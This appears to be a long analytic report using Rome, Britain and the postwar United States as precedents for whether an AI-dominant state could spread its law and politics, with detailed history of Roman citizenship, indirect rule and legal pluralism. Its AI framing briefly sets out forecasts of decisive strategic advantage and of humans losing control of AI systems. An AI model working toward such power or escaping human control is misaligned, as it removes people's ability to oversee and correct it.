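# Rome, Britain and America as precedents for a single AI-dominant state

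## The three orders and the question they are asked to answer

The Roman Empire, the British Empire and the United States after 1945 each set the main rules for a large part of the world in its day. Each also changed the peoples it conquered, settled, traded with or defended. Their judges adopted its legal ideas, their merchants and officials learned its language, and their politicians copied its assemblies. Some of these borrowings outlived the power they came from, but much else that the three powers tried to spread never took hold.

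People have long compared Rome, Britain and America. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of political scientist G. John Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), quotes the British Labour politician Harold Laski, who claimed in 1947 that America already had a more direct and pervasive influence than Rome or Britain ever had. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given the comparison a new use, because some writers expect the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. If one did, would its law, language and politics become the world's?

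### Empires and hegemons

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules that other states live by, whether or not it governs them. The rules, institutions and dependencies it maintains form a hegemonic order. According to *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, an Oxford Research Encyclopedia article, scholars of international political economy gave the word roughly this meaning in the 1970s, using it for a single state that leads in creating and maintaining the basic rules of the international system.

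That definition covers two arrangements that feel very different to the people living in them. One is formal empire. In *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, the historians Crooks and Parsons define an empire as a large and durable polity whose core society holds formal, authoritarian power over subordinated peoples in outlying territories gained or kept by coercion. The other is leadership among states that keep their own governments.

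Ikenberry distinguishes empire from liberal hegemony by what the dominant state controls. An empire has final authority over its subordinates' domestic and foreign policy, and its own rules do not bind it. A liberal hegemon focuses on other states' foreign policy. It provides security and open markets, bargains with weaker governments, and follows, to varying degrees, the rules it sponsors. Actual orders fall somewhere between the two.

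Critics distrust the distinction. *Soft Sells*, a review of Ikenberry's work in The Nation, argues that it reflects a wish to defend America against the charge of empire. In *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, the sociologists Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) accept that a state can control others without conquering them, but they still call the American system of client states a kind of empire, one that exploits less and relies more on consent than its predecessors did. For the spread of values, the label matters less than who writes the law in the weaker country. British officials could draft a penal code for India, whereas American officials, outside occupied countries such as Germany and Japan after 1945, mostly had to persuade, pay or pressure a foreign government to change its laws.

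Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) gives an economic explanation for why leadership replaced conquest. Before the Industrial Revolution, productivity hardly grew, so a state that wanted more wealth had to take more land, and a state's power depended largely on its territory. Once technology and trade became the better route to wealth, governing foreigners became less profitable. British and then American hegemony replaced the old cycle of empires. If Gilpin is right, industrial wealth gave the strongest states less reason to govern other societies, although it increased their ability to change them.

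Hegemony has another sense, which comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937). He argued from a Fascist prison that a ruling class in a modern state governs largely by winning consent through schools, churches, newspapers and associations, while keeping force in reserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* quotes his formula for this mixture: "hegemony protected by the armour of coercion".

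### Rome, Britain and America in outline

Rome began as the head of an alliance system in Italy. From the second century BCE it came to dominate, and later to govern as a formal empire, the lands around the Mediterranean and much of western Europe, the most densely populated lands west of Mesopotamia. It lost much of that territory in the fifth and seventh centuries CE. These dates come from the historian Walter Scheidel, whom Heller quotes in *Walter Scheidel, Approaching the Roman Economy*.

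The size of Rome's population is uncertain. Milanovic (2019), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region, c. 14–700*, gives a usual range of 50 to 60 million inhabitants in the early first century, out of a world population of 200 to 300 million, which puts Rome's share between a sixth and just under a third. For the empire's political peak, in the first and early second centuries, Jongman (2019) reports estimates of 60 to 90 million and adds that almost no documents on population survive outside Egypt. Output is even less certain. Scheidel, in *Roman population size*, considers it impossible to measure Roman GDP directly from the evidence, so any figure for Rome's share of world production relies on guesswork.

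Rome was also never literally a world power. The Roman and Han Chinese empires were comparable in size and together held up to half of humanity, as Scheidel points out in *Rome and China* (2009). Rome dominated a region and had little contact with Han China, its only equal.

Britain was the foremost industrial and naval power of the nineteenth century. At its greatest extent its empire covered 35.5 million square kilometres, by the measurements Chase-Dunn and Zhai use, or roughly a quarter of the earth's land. Britain governed its colonies, and Ikenberry stresses that it did not do so liberally, since none was a democracy. Beyond the colonies, from 1846, when it repealed the Corn Laws (its tariffs on imported grain), Britain oversaw a trading order based on open markets, the gold standard and freedom of the seas. It was therefore an empire to an Indian peasant but a hegemon to a German manufacturer.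 Most of the colonies became independent in the two decades after 1947.

The American order dates from 1945. The United States then held its largest share ever of the world's economic and military power, because the war had ruined the other great powers. It sponsored the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, helped pay for Europe's recovery, and signed treaties for military bases with governments that kept their formal sovereignty. Chase-Dunn and Zhai add that it invaded when influence and covert action had failed to produce a cooperative regime. By Ikenberry's account, the United States consulted and agreed rules most with Western Europe and Japan, kept separate security ties in East Asia, and was often "crudely imperial" in parts of Latin America and the Middle East.

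The United States' economic and military shares have since fallen, while China's have risen. Chase-Dunn and Zhai reproduce a model from the Pardee Center at the University of Denver that projects China overtaking the United States on a broad index of power in 2040. Such projections deserve some suspicion, because scholars in the 1970s also took American decline for granted, and *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity* judges that they were wrong.

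The descriptions above measure Rome by population, Britain by land, and America by its shares of output and military spending. These measures show that each power was very large for its time, but they cannot be used to rank the three.

### The AI-dominant state

An AI-dominant state is one whose lead in AI gives it more economic and military power than all other states combined. No such state exists in late 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a greater lead, one large enough to allow complete world domination. A state could be AI-dominant without having that advantage. It might produce more than the rest of the world combined and still hesitate to confront a rival with a few hundred nuclear missiles.

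*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert forecasts into three camps, of which only the dominance doctrine predicts that a state or company will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its supporters reason that once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, any lead will compound, and the leader can then develop weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents easily. Models of how large such a lead could grow differ widely. Supporters of the extinction doctrine accept much of this reasoning but expect humans to lose control of the systems, in which case no state's values would spread. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance among states, so the leading country would be a familiar kind of hegemon.

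The question about law, language and politics assumes a contested forecast. It also assumes that the winner remains internally stable, but Amadori and colleagues note that a state could win an AI race and then lose that stability.

An AI-dominant state would lie outside the range of the historical cases. Rome ruled at most about a third of the world's people. America probably came closest to outweighing everyone else, but only for a few years from 1945, when much of the industrial world was in ruins. Gilpin wrote that no state has ever completely controlled an international system. Reasoning from these precedents to an AI-dominant state is therefore extrapolation and likely to produce errors.

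### Measuring what spreads

Value diffusion is the spread of a dominant power's law, language, institutions or political beliefs to other peoples. It can be measured by its reach (how many places adopt them), its depth (how far they change what ordinary people do or believe) and its persistence (whether they outlast the power that spread them).

Suppose a newly independent state copies a foreign bill of rights word for word, but its police keep arresting newspaper editors. A count of constitutions would record another success for the country that wrote the original, although the depth of adoption is close to nil. If the text stays in force for fifty years after that country has lost its influence, persistence will also look excellent, even though the press is still not free.

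Gilpin suggests a real contrast of this kind. Arab and other earlier conquerors, he writes, transformed the religion and civilisation of the people they ruled. Societies under modern Western empires adopted Western science and technology but generally rejected Western moral and religious values, above all where a powerful religion was already in place. He makes this claim in a footnote, without figures. The growth of Christianity in sub-Saharan Africa fits it badly, unless the rejection was mostly limited to places with a powerful existing religion. The contrast still shows why a single score for "influence" would mislead.

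Persistence can be tested only after a power has gone. Rome's western provinces provide about fifteen centuries of evidence, and Britain's former colonies provide less than one. The American order is weaker than it was but still stands, so any account of what would survive it is conjecture.

Values spread in several ways. A legal transplant is a law or legal system that one society takes from another and puts into force, whether or not it was ordered to. Older law often stays in use alongside the new law, and legal pluralism means that several systems of law are in force in the same territory. Emulation is copying a successful power by choice, without threat or payment. A distant capital usually depends on intermediaries, the local elites and officials through whom it rules or exerts influence, and who bargain over what they will carry out. A dominant state can also pressure others through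 a chokepoint, a part of a shared network that it can cut them off from, such as the clearing of dollar payments or the supply of advanced chips.

An attempt to spread a value can provoke backlash, which is resistance that leaves the value weaker or its opponents stronger than before. A leader's success can also undermine it through technology diffusion, in which others acquire its techniques by trade, copying, publication or theft. Gilpin thinks the European empires of the late nineteenth century were so short-lived because colonised peoples quickly learned the colonisers' ways and soon made empire too expensive to keep. Lock-in would be the opposite outcome, in which nothing can displace a regime or a set of values for a very long time. Whether AI could produce lock-in is disputed.

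### What three cases can prove

This report examines Rome, Britain and America because they succeeded. That makes it hard to explain their success, since failed empires may have had the same habits. Gilpin counts both world wars as attempts to unite the international system by force, and neither left an order that anyone now studies as a model. A sample of winners will exaggerate how far power spreads values, so success in all three cases proves rather little. Failure in all three is more informative, because weaker powers probably could not do what the most successful ones on record could not.

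The later orders borrowed from the earlier ones, so the three are not independent trials. The United States grew out of British colonies and took its main language and much of its law from them. Its founders named their upper house after the Roman Senate, and generations of British administrators learned about empire from Latin authors at school. A trait that all three share may be a general feature of dominant powers, or it may be a single tradition that passed from Rome to Britain and then to America. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and studying the same three cases in more detail does not solve it.

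Choosing other precedents might change some conclusions but not others. Crooks and Parsons collect studies of Song China, the Incas, the early Caliphates, the Ottomans and Spain as well as Rome and Britain, so their finding that small numbers of officials limited direct rule does not depend on looking only at Rome and its Western successors. The choice of cases matters more for how long an order's culture lasts. Spain and the Caliphates left religions and languages that hundreds of millions of people still practise and speak, while most of Eastern Europe dropped the Soviet system within about two years of being free to do so. In Ikenberry's *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics* (2014), a volume of essays on Gilpin's book, the political scientist Charles Kupchan compares Britain and America with the Ottomans and Imperial China. He concludes that each hegemon builds its own culture into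 its order, and that the American order expresses American ideals more than universal ones. If he is right, liberal values spread partly because powerful states held them, and a different AI-dominant state would spread different values.

Scholars disagree about whether the past is a guide at all. Gilpin held that the basic nature of international relations has not changed since Thucydides described the wars of the Greek cities in the fifth century BCE. Ikenberry replies that states, technologies, violence and ideas do change, and not in cycles, so the future never simply repeats the past. AI seems to support Ikenberry strongly. But Gilpin also argues that a state expands until the next step costs as much as it brings in, and this part of his theory survives the objection because it allows those costs to vary. As a state expands, distance drains its strength, rivals combine against it, and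 administration grows more expensive. Gilpin cites the historian Mark Elvin, who thought that the Chinese Empire's costs tended to rise geometrically with its size while its resources rose only arithmetically.

Used this way, the precedents show the constraints that stopped earlier powers, and we can then ask how AI might change each one. Gilpin allowed that the British and American hegemonies might prove only an interlude in the age of empires, and that ambitious states would try conquest again if conditions made it profitable. AI officials and soldiers that needed neither pay nor local allies would be one such condition.

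## Ruling through local elites: few officials and shared citizenship

A conquering government rarely has enough staff to find out who owns what, collect taxes, judge disputes and keep order among people whose language its officials may not speak. It therefore relies on local elites, usually the landowners, priests, chiefs or town councillors who already do these jobs. They cooperate as long as they keep their land, their rank and most of their customs. If the government later wants to spread a law or a belief that threatens any of these, it needs the same people's help, and they can delay the change, weaken it or use it for their own ends.

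### Government without bureaucracy

In *Government without Bureaucracy in the Roman Empire*, the historians Garnsey and Saller count only around 350 elite officials in Rome, Italy and the provinces under the Severan emperors, who came to power in 193 CE. That is about one for every 170,000 people in an empire of some 60 million. The governor of Africa, a province that covered much of modern Libya, Tunisia and eastern Algeria, took with him one junior magistrate for the finances, a group of friends to advise him, and a small staff of freedmen and slaves. Senior officials had no special training, and their appointments depended more on patronage than on formal rules. Garnsey and Saller estimate that China employed perhaps twenty times as many functionaries in proportion to its size.

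That comparison counts only people who worked for the central government. Crooks and Parsons cite the historian Michael Whitby, who notes that cities did much of Rome's administration and that this work never appeared among the emperor's costs. Garnsey and Saller argue that the whole system depended on these cities. Each city had a council and magistrates and controlled a rural territory. Its leading men raised the taxes, found transport animals, housed visiting officials, maintained the aqueducts and staged the festivals. They paid for much of this through liturgies, public duties that wealthy men fulfilled by paying or by serving in person. The rich had good reason to accept this burden, because it effectively reserved local office for them.

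Emperors asked for little beyond order and revenue. They attempted no sweeping social reforms and kept the practices of earlier rulers where they could. Spaniards had paid their main tax as a lump sum and Sicilians had paid theirs as a tithe of their produce, and such differences continued under the emperors. In Egypt the Romans kept the complicated bureaucracy of the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty they had overthrown.

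Oversight of cities tightened over time. Cities came to need the emperor's permission to levy a new tax or build at public expense, and from the late first century some received a curator to watch their finances. In about 109 CE the emperor Trajan sent Pliny the Younger to Bithynia-Pontus, in northern Turkey, to examine the accounts of every city, including those whose privileges normally kept governors out. Garnsey and Saller consider this mission highly unusual, so Pliny's letters to Trajan, which make Roman rule look very intrusive, may not show how Rome usually governed.

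Where cities were scarce, Rome created them, mostly for practical reasons. Tymandus, a town in central Asia Minor, won city status because its people assured the emperor that they could supply enough councillors. Augustus forced people from the surrounding country to move into Patrae, in Greece. Some foundations in the Balkans had the title of city but never grew beyond villages, partly because the councillors preferred to stay on their estates. A map of Roman cities therefore exaggerates how many people lived in a Roman way.

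Roman-style constitutions spread mainly in the West, especially in Spain and North Africa. They spread less in the Greek East because city-states there already had their own constitutions, and Rome accommodated them.

### What Rome offered in return

Rome also gave local elites a way to join the ruling people. A town could become a *municipium*, with a standard Roman form of constitution, or a *colonia*, which modelled itself directly on Rome. The two became almost indistinguishable in practice, but towns still wanted the title of *colonia* because it was more prestigious. When Italica, the emperor Hadrian's home town in Spain, asked to become a *colonia*, Hadrian said he was surprised that it wanted to give up its own laws.

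In towns with the Latin right, an intermediate status, a man who held a magistracy gained Roman citizenship for himself and his close relatives. Under a more generous version, which historians usually credit to Hadrian, a seat on the council was enough. Non-citizens could also earn citizenship by serving about 25 years in the auxiliary regiments or the fleet. Slaves formally freed by a Roman citizen became citizens too, and the emperor could enfranchise a person, a family or a whole city. According to Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, citizenship protected people from summary violence by Roman officials and gave them the right to appeal a death sentence.

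Rome's policy of sharing citizenship came partly from a war. Its Italian allies revolted in 91 BCE, and by the end of the fighting in 88 BCE Rome had granted citizenship to all free inhabitants of peninsular Italy. Rome was more selective in the provinces, where chartered towns usually gave citizenship only to magistrates or councillors, the men whose cooperation Rome needed most. Their descendants could rise as high as emperor, as Septimius Severus of Lepcis Magna in North Africa did in 193 CE.

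### How many provincials became citizens

In 212 or early 213 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all, or nearly all, free inhabitants of the empire. Historians long assumed that citizenship had already spread widely and that his edict only completed the process. A. N. Sherwin-White, the leading authority on the subject, wrote of a "flood tide" of new citizens by the late first century. Others came to doubt this because so many people in the eastern provinces later bore the family name Aurelius, which new citizens took from Caracalla. But most surviving names come from people who could afford an inscription, so neither side could say what share of provincials had been citizens before the edict.

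Lavan estimated the number of citizens from the routes to citizenship instead of from names. He identified five routes: military service, office in a Latin town, the freeing of slaves, grants to individuals and grants to whole communities. The number of people who could become citizens by each route depended on things historians know something about, such as the size of the army, the proportion of soldiers who lived to their discharge, and the number of Latin towns. He gave about forty such quantities a lowest and a highest possible value. For slaves, the range was 6 to 20 per cent of the provincial population. His model then followed the citizen and non-citizen populations year by year from 14 CE to 212, allowing for natural growth, Italian veterans who settled abroad and the plague that broke out in 165.

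Lavan estimated that citizens made up 7 per cent of free provincials in 212 if he set every quantity in his model to the value least favourable to the spread of citizenship, and 85 per cent if he set every quantity to the most favourable value. That range is too wide to be of much use, but each end requires all the quantities to be extreme at once. He therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from their ranges. The citizen share fell between 15 and 33 per cent in 95 per cent of the runs, with a median of 23 per cent. In 14 CE the share had been about 4 to 7 per cent.

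These percentages follow from Lavan's ranges, which are his own judgements. He chose them to overstate both the number of citizens and the spread of results, so his upper limit of a third is firmer than his lower limit. However, the historian Michael Crawford has proposed that 6 to 7 million citizens already lived outside Italy at the start of the period. That is more than twice the highest number Lavan allowed, and Lavan set the proposal aside without discussing it. If Crawford is right, the share in 212 could well have passed a third.

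Even at 23 per cent, citizenship would have spread far beyond the local elite, since the class that supplied town councillors made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the free population. Army service was an important route to citizenship for poorer men. *The army and the spread of Roman citizenship* (Lavan 2019) estimates that between 0.9 and 1.6 million soldiers and their children became citizens from AD 14 to 212, or about 4,500 to 8,000 people a year. This is significantly fewer than earlier scholars had suggested.

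The share of citizens did not rise steadily everywhere. Lavan (2021), in *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia*, compared second-century lists of office-holders and of delegations to the oracle at Klaros from cities in the province, in what is now western Turkey. The proportion of citizens may have risen in Ephesos, but it seems to have stalled in Chios, Herakleia Salbake and Phokaia, and may have fallen in Kyzikos and Laodikeia. Emperors were making fewer grants of citizenship, new families kept entering the upper class, and Roman law often denied citizenship to the children of a citizen and a non-citizen. Most of Lavan's simulations for the whole empire also show slower growth in the second century. Emperors promoted fewer towns, and from 140 they stopped giving citizenship to the existing children of auxiliary soldiers.

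Caracalla's edict was therefore a sharp break. Lavan estimates that 67 to 85 per cent of free provincials still lacked citizenship just before the edict. It changed their status at once, although local legal customs survived. Lavan thinks the grant may have strengthened loyalty to Rome and helped the empire hold together through the crises of the third century. His evidence is circumstantial, namely that many new citizens seem to have used the name Aurelius by choice.

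### Who became Roman, and how far

Citizenship is an imperfect guide to culture. *Roman and Local Citizenship in the Long Second Century CE*, edited by Lavan and the historian Clifford Ando, describes a citizenship that remained exclusive despite remarkable political and cultural integration. People could thus adopt Roman ways without being citizens, and a citizen could still fight Rome, as Julius Civilis did when he led a revolt on the Rhine in 69 CE.

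Historians call the cultural change Romanization and have argued for more than a century about who caused it. Francis Haverfield, in *The Romanization of Roman Britain* (1905), regarded it as a gift of civilisation. He argued that provincial elites adopted Roman culture first and the lower classes followed, until the native culture had largely disappeared. Haverfield wrote when the British Empire was near its height, and later critics suspected that it had shaped his view of Rome.

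Martin Millett's *The Romanization of Britain* (1990) argues that the Britons themselves initiated Romanization. Local leaders adopted Roman towns, houses and manners to display their rank under the new rulers, and the people below them copied them. This explains how so few officials could preside over so much cultural change, which Haverfield's account leaves unclear.

In *Becoming Roman* (1998), a study of Gaul, Greg Woolf argues that Roman culture was itself changing as the empire grew, and that Gauls helped to make the new imperial culture they joined. He rejects the idea that one finished culture replaced another. Woolf also stresses regional differences. In the East, people could become Roman in some respects and remain thoroughly Greek in others.

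David Mattingly thinks such accounts make Roman rule look too gentle. His *An Imperial Possession* (2006) treats Roman Britain as an occupied country, with a large garrison and an economy that the conquerors exploited. Soldiers, townspeople and farmers experienced the empire differently, and many country people went on living much as before.

The surviving evidence favours studies of the elite, because mosaics and inscriptions have outlasted any trace of what farmers thought. This is a reason to heed Mattingly's warning about the majority, but it does not refute Millett. A British chief who built himself a bath-house may well have chosen to do so, but he chose after a conquest, with soldiers nearby and rewards on offer, so it was not pure emulation. Tacitus, whose father-in-law Agricola governed Britain, noticed this mixture of choice and coercion at the time. He wrote that the Britons mistook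 baths and banquets for civilisation when these were part of their enslavement. Crooks and Parsons make a similar point about bargaining in empires generally, since one side often negotiated under threat of force.

### Indirect rule in the British Empire

Britain also governed its empire with few officials. Crooks and Parsons report that in 1903 the Colonial Office in London had a staff of 113 and left authority to each colony's governor. The Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that ran British India, had little more than a thousand members for well over 200 million people. Each member relied on at least a thousand Indian subordinates, and districts were so large that he might see a village once in five years. British magistrates left policing to local men. When those men tortured suspects, the magistrates could blame Indian conditions, and the torture continued even though Britain had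 promised to end it.

Frederick Lugard, who governed Northern Nigeria and later all of Nigeria, turned this dependence into a doctrine called indirect rule. An African ruler kept his title, his courts and a share of the taxes. In return, he followed the advice of a British resident and gave up practices such as slave-raiding. The system suited the Muslim emirates of the north, which already had judges and tax collectors. Many Igbo communities in the south-east had no chiefs, so the British appointed some. Lugard presented his intermediaries as holders of traditional authority, but Crooks and Parsons consider them essentially imperial creations at the lowest level of the administration.

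The Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani argues in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that the policy produced despots. A colonial chief could make rules, judge cases, collect taxes and punish offenders. British force backed him, and he escaped many of the checks that had restrained earlier rulers. Colonial law gave rights to a mainly white minority of citizens and left the rural majority as subjects under a "customary" law that officials had helped to define. Many governments kept this rural system after independence. If Mamdani is right, a foreign power that leaves local custom in place may still transform it by making local rulers no longer answerable to their people.

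The sociologist Matthew Lange looked for lasting effects of indirect rule in 33 former British colonies. He measured indirect rule by the share of court cases that customary courts heard in 1955. Chiefs, rather than colonial judges, presided over these courts. Colonies with higher shares tended to have weaker states and less democracy after independence. This correlation does not prove that indirect rule was the cause, because Britain chose direct rule for small islands and ports, where it was easier and where good government may have been easier too. Botswana does not fit the pattern, since Britain governed it largely through chiefs and it became one of Africa's most stable democracies.

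Britain did not offer its intermediaries the kind of membership Rome had. Indians were subjects of the Crown, and Queen Victoria promised in 1858 to admit them to office regardless of race. But until 1922 candidates could sit the open examination for the Indian Civil Service only in London, and just before the First World War Indians held about one in twenty of its posts. In 1883 the government of India proposed to let Indian judges try Europeans in country districts, but it weakened the measure after European residents protested. Even Thomas Macaulay's policy of English schooling, adopted in 1835, was meant to train interpreters between the rulers and the ruled.

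The British and Indians also became more separate in private life. Some employees of the East India Company had married Indian women in the eighteenth century, but in the nineteenth, missionaries' criticism and racial theories made such marriages socially unacceptable. Crooks and Parsons connect this separation to how empires justify themselves. A state claims legitimacy because it treats its people uniformly, whereas an empire that rules different peoples differently often needs to hold that the governed are inferior. Britain created a common citizenship for itself and its colonies in 1948, but India was already independent, and from 1962 Parliament restricted the right of many of these citizens to enter Britain.

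Rome's generosity with citizenship had limits. Millions of people in its provinces were slaves, whom even the edict of 212 did not make citizens, and most free provincials lacked citizenship for the first two centuries of rule by emperors. Still, a Spanish or African councillor could reasonably hope that his loyalty would earn his family Roman citizenship, whereas an Indian graduate could pass Britain's hardest examination and his colleagues would still regard him as a native.

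### Allies that choose their own leaders

The United States has mostly worked through foreign governments that it does not appoint. Their leaders depend on their own voters, parties or armies, so they can refuse requests that a Roman councillor or a Nigerian chief would have found dangerous to refuse. Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated command in 1966 and made American forces leave. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991. In 2003 Turkey's parliament rejected its own government's request to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory.

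None of the three countries stopped being an ally. The United States has been less tolerant elsewhere, and in 1953 it helped overthrow Iran's elected government. But where it accepts a refusal, it can influence an ally's domestic law only as far as that country's politicians can defend the changes at home.

### When more officials weaken an empire

A government whose intermediaries obstruct it may try to replace them with its own staff. Crooks and Parsons describe a "Goldilocks paradox" in which an empire needs a bureaucracy but will not last long if it has too much of one. New officials take over the taxes, courts and appointments that gave local elites their income and standing, so those elites have less reason to cooperate, even though the government still needs them. In British North America and Spanish America, closer control from the capital eroded the settlers' attachment to their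 kings. European rule in Africa collapsed while the colonial bureaucracy was expanding after 1945.

Faster communication let the capital supervise more closely, but this exposed the corruption that had given local officials and settlers a stake in the empire. It also disrupted the informal channels through which rulers had learned what their subjects were thinking. A large staff did not guarantee control either. Song China had more than 30,000 officials and perhaps 200,000 clerks, but they could not reach far into a society of 100 million people, and in the south the state shared power with some 350 chiefdoms. AI officials might make up for a shortage of staff, but the elites they displaced would have the same grievance as the empire's local officials and settlers.

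The paradox is difficult to test. The right amount of bureaucracy varies with time, place and culture, so an excess may be recognisable only after the empire has broken up. In Africa, the new administrators arrived at the same time as nationalist parties, and after the war had impoverished Britain and France, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the administrators caused.

Rome itself later expanded its civil service, to perhaps 34,000 officials, and survived for a long time. Whitby's chapter *The Late Roman Empire Was before All Things a Bureaucratic State* (2016) describes full-time salaried officials, organised in central and regional hierarchies that outlasted coups and even Italy's passage from Roman to Ostrogothic rule. Crooks and Parsons explain such cases by assimilation, which had gone so far that the empire was becoming a single large state. They cite the historian Chris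 Wickham, who observed that the centrally appointed officials of the fifth and early sixth centuries tended to be local aristocrats. By then, free people in the provinces had been Roman citizens for more than two hundred years.

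## Law: what was imposed, what was copied and what survived

Towns whose councillors raised taxes for Rome usually also judged their own disputes under their own law. Roman private law still became one of the two most widely copied bodies of law, but mostly after the western empire had fallen. The other is English common law, which Britain spread through its own judges and statutes while leaving much local law in place.

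### Rome and the laws of its subjects

Ando's *The Rise of the Indigenous Jurists* (2023) dates the first surviving grants of legal autonomy to the second century BCE. When a community in Spain surrendered in 104 BCE, the Roman commander gave back its land, buildings and laws for as long as the Roman people and Senate wished. Dozens of such grants survive from across the empire, and cities sent embassies to ask new emperors to confirm theirs.

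Rome took more interest in who ran the cities. It required them to elect magistrates from men who met a property qualification, to seat former magistrates in a council, and to let the council vote on laws. Lucius Mummius, who conquered Greece in 146 BCE, ended the democracies there and set property qualifications for office. Pompey's rules for Bithynia, from 64 or 63 BCE, barred men under thirty from magistracies, and Pliny found them still in force about 175 years later. Such rules may have changed little where the rich already governed, but they gave Rome a similar class of office-holders to deal with in every province, and those men could keep their own laws on marriage, debt and inheritance.

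The Roman governor toured his province and heard appeals from local courts, but even he did not simply apply Roman law. Trajan advised Pliny that it was always safest to follow the law of each city. Ando believes that Rome never compelled a subject city outside its own citizen body to use Roman law. Romans justified this by reserving their legal forms for citizens, but Ando thinks they adopted the principle partly because Rome lacked the means to impose its law on provincial townspeople, or even to teach it to them. A state with enough trained judges, human or artificial, might be less tolerant of local law.

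Ando's judgement does not cover towns with the Latin right, which were no longer wholly foreign to Rome. The late first-century charter of Irni, a small town in southern Spain, required the townspeople to follow the law of Roman citizens on any matter the charter left out. A few Roman rules also bound everyone. Besson (2020), in *Constitutio Antoniniana*, cites a ban on excessive and groundless cruelty to slaves, and a rule against freeing slaves to cheat creditors, which Hadrian extended to non-citizens. Rome also borrowed law. When a man complained to Antoninus Pius about goods seized after a shipwreck, the emperor replied that the case should be decided under the sea law of Rhodes, provided it did not conflict with Roman law.

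Egypt is the best test of Roman tolerance of local law, since Rome left no courts there outside its own system. Yet Alonso (2013), in *The Status of Peregrine Law in Egypt*, shows that Roman courts kept applying Greek and Egyptian law, and even accepted marriages between brothers and sisters, which Roman law forbade for citizens. He knows of only one clear case in which they rejected a local rule. It comes from a petition of 186 CE by a woman named Dionysia, whose father claimed a right under Egyptian law to take a married daughter away from her husband. She cited earlier decisions in which Roman judges had refused to enforce that right. *Law, status and agency in the Roman provinces* (Czajkowski and Eckhardt, 2018) describes Rome as imposing uniform jurisdiction on Egypt but not uniform law.

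### How Roman courts changed local law

Roman jurists advised a governor who wanted to apply local law to look first for written rules, then for established custom, then for whatever most resembled it, and to use the law of the city of Rome only if all of these failed. The jurist Ulpian added that when someone relied on a custom, the judge should first ask whether a court had ever upheld it in a contested case.

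According to Ando, this procedure changed local law even though it was meant to respect it. Cities now had reason to write their rules down, keep records of trials and argue from precedent. They also needed people who could explain local law to a foreign judge, and members of the local elite took on the work. Experts in local law appear in large numbers on tombstones and public inscriptions only from the second century CE, when evidence for the governors' courts also becomes plentiful. Ando concludes that the local civil law we can study was itself an effect of the empire.

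The timing supports Ando less firmly than he suggests. People put up more inscriptions of every kind in the second century, so legal experts may have become more visible without becoming much more common. He also warns that the published data on these inscriptions are unreliable. His account of the incentives is still persuasive, because a litigant who might end up before a Roman governor had good reason to present his case in a form the governor would recognise.

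Some provincials went further and borrowed Roman forms that they did not need. Czajkowski and Eckhardt discuss the papers of Babatha and Salome Komaise, two Judaean women in a village that Rome annexed in 106 CE as part of its province of Arabia. Hardly anyone in these papers was a Roman citizen, yet six of the documents contain a version of the *stipulatio*, a Roman contract made by a formal question and a matching answer. One of the six records a deposit, which was already binding without a *stipulatio*. The villagers probably hoped that a Roman judge would view a Roman-looking document more favourably. This was close to emulation, although Roman judges had authority there only because Rome had annexed the village.

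Kerneis, in *Legal pluralism in the Western Roman Empire*, argues that the peoples of western Europe had legal systems of their own before Roman rule. Historians used to think they had none, and that Roman law spread easily there for that reason. Kerneis points to a second-century tile from Châteaubleau, near Paris, with a text in Gaulish that seems to combine a bride's consent, the basis of marriage under Roman law, with a Celtic husband's gift of cattle. The tile is weak evidence, because scholars understand Gaulish poorly and its translator first took the text for a wedding song. Kerneis also cites lead tablets from Bath and Uley, in Britain, on which victims of theft used Roman legal terms to ask a god to punish the thief. Together, the tile and the tablets make it hard to believe that the West had no law of its own, but they don't show how most disputes ended.

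### The edict of 212 and local practice

Caracalla's grant of citizenship removed the official reason for keeping Roman law from most free provincials. The German jurist Rudolf Sohm summed up the older view of the result as one emperor, one empire, one law. Czajkowski and Eckhardt connect this view with the legal unification and empire-building that European states were pursuing when scholars developed it.

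Ludwig Mitteis, an Austrian legal historian, had already undermined that view in 1891. In *Reichsrecht und Volksrecht* (roughly, "imperial law and people's law"), he compared the official law with papyri and other documents from the eastern provinces and found that the new citizens had kept many of their old ways of marrying, lending and inheriting. Scholars then argued for decades over the legal status of these practices. Ernst Schönbauer held that people kept their local citizenship beside the Roman one, and so kept a right to their local law. Vincenzo Arangio-Ruiz thought that Roman law was now the only valid law and that judges merely tolerated departures from it. Joseph Mélèze-Modrzejewski took a middle position, in which local law survived as custom wherever it did not offend Roman principles.

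After Caracalla's edict of 212 extended Roman citizenship to most free people in the empire, Egyptians put the *stipulatio*, a Roman clause recording a formal promise, into almost every kind of contract, often where it had no legal effect. The same clause became common on the Euphrates. But Besson notes that people at Leukopetra in Macedonia went on freeing slaves in ways unknown to Roman civil law. Palme, in *Griechische Rechtsgeschäfte für römische Bürger*, places the victory of Roman law mainly after the edict. The direction of change is probably not in doubt, but its speed is. Contracts took generations to follow the edict, and a Roman clause at the bottom of a Greek contract shows only that the scribe had learned to copy it.

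### Roman law after Rome

Justinian, who ruled the eastern empire from Constantinople, ordered a compilation of Roman law half a century after the western empire fell. His commissioners published the *Digest*, a collection of extracts from the classical jurists, in 533. He boasted that they had reduced three million lines to 150,000. They dropped most of the rules on how Roman courts should treat local law because these no longer mattered to him. This is one reason the older system is so hard to reconstruct.

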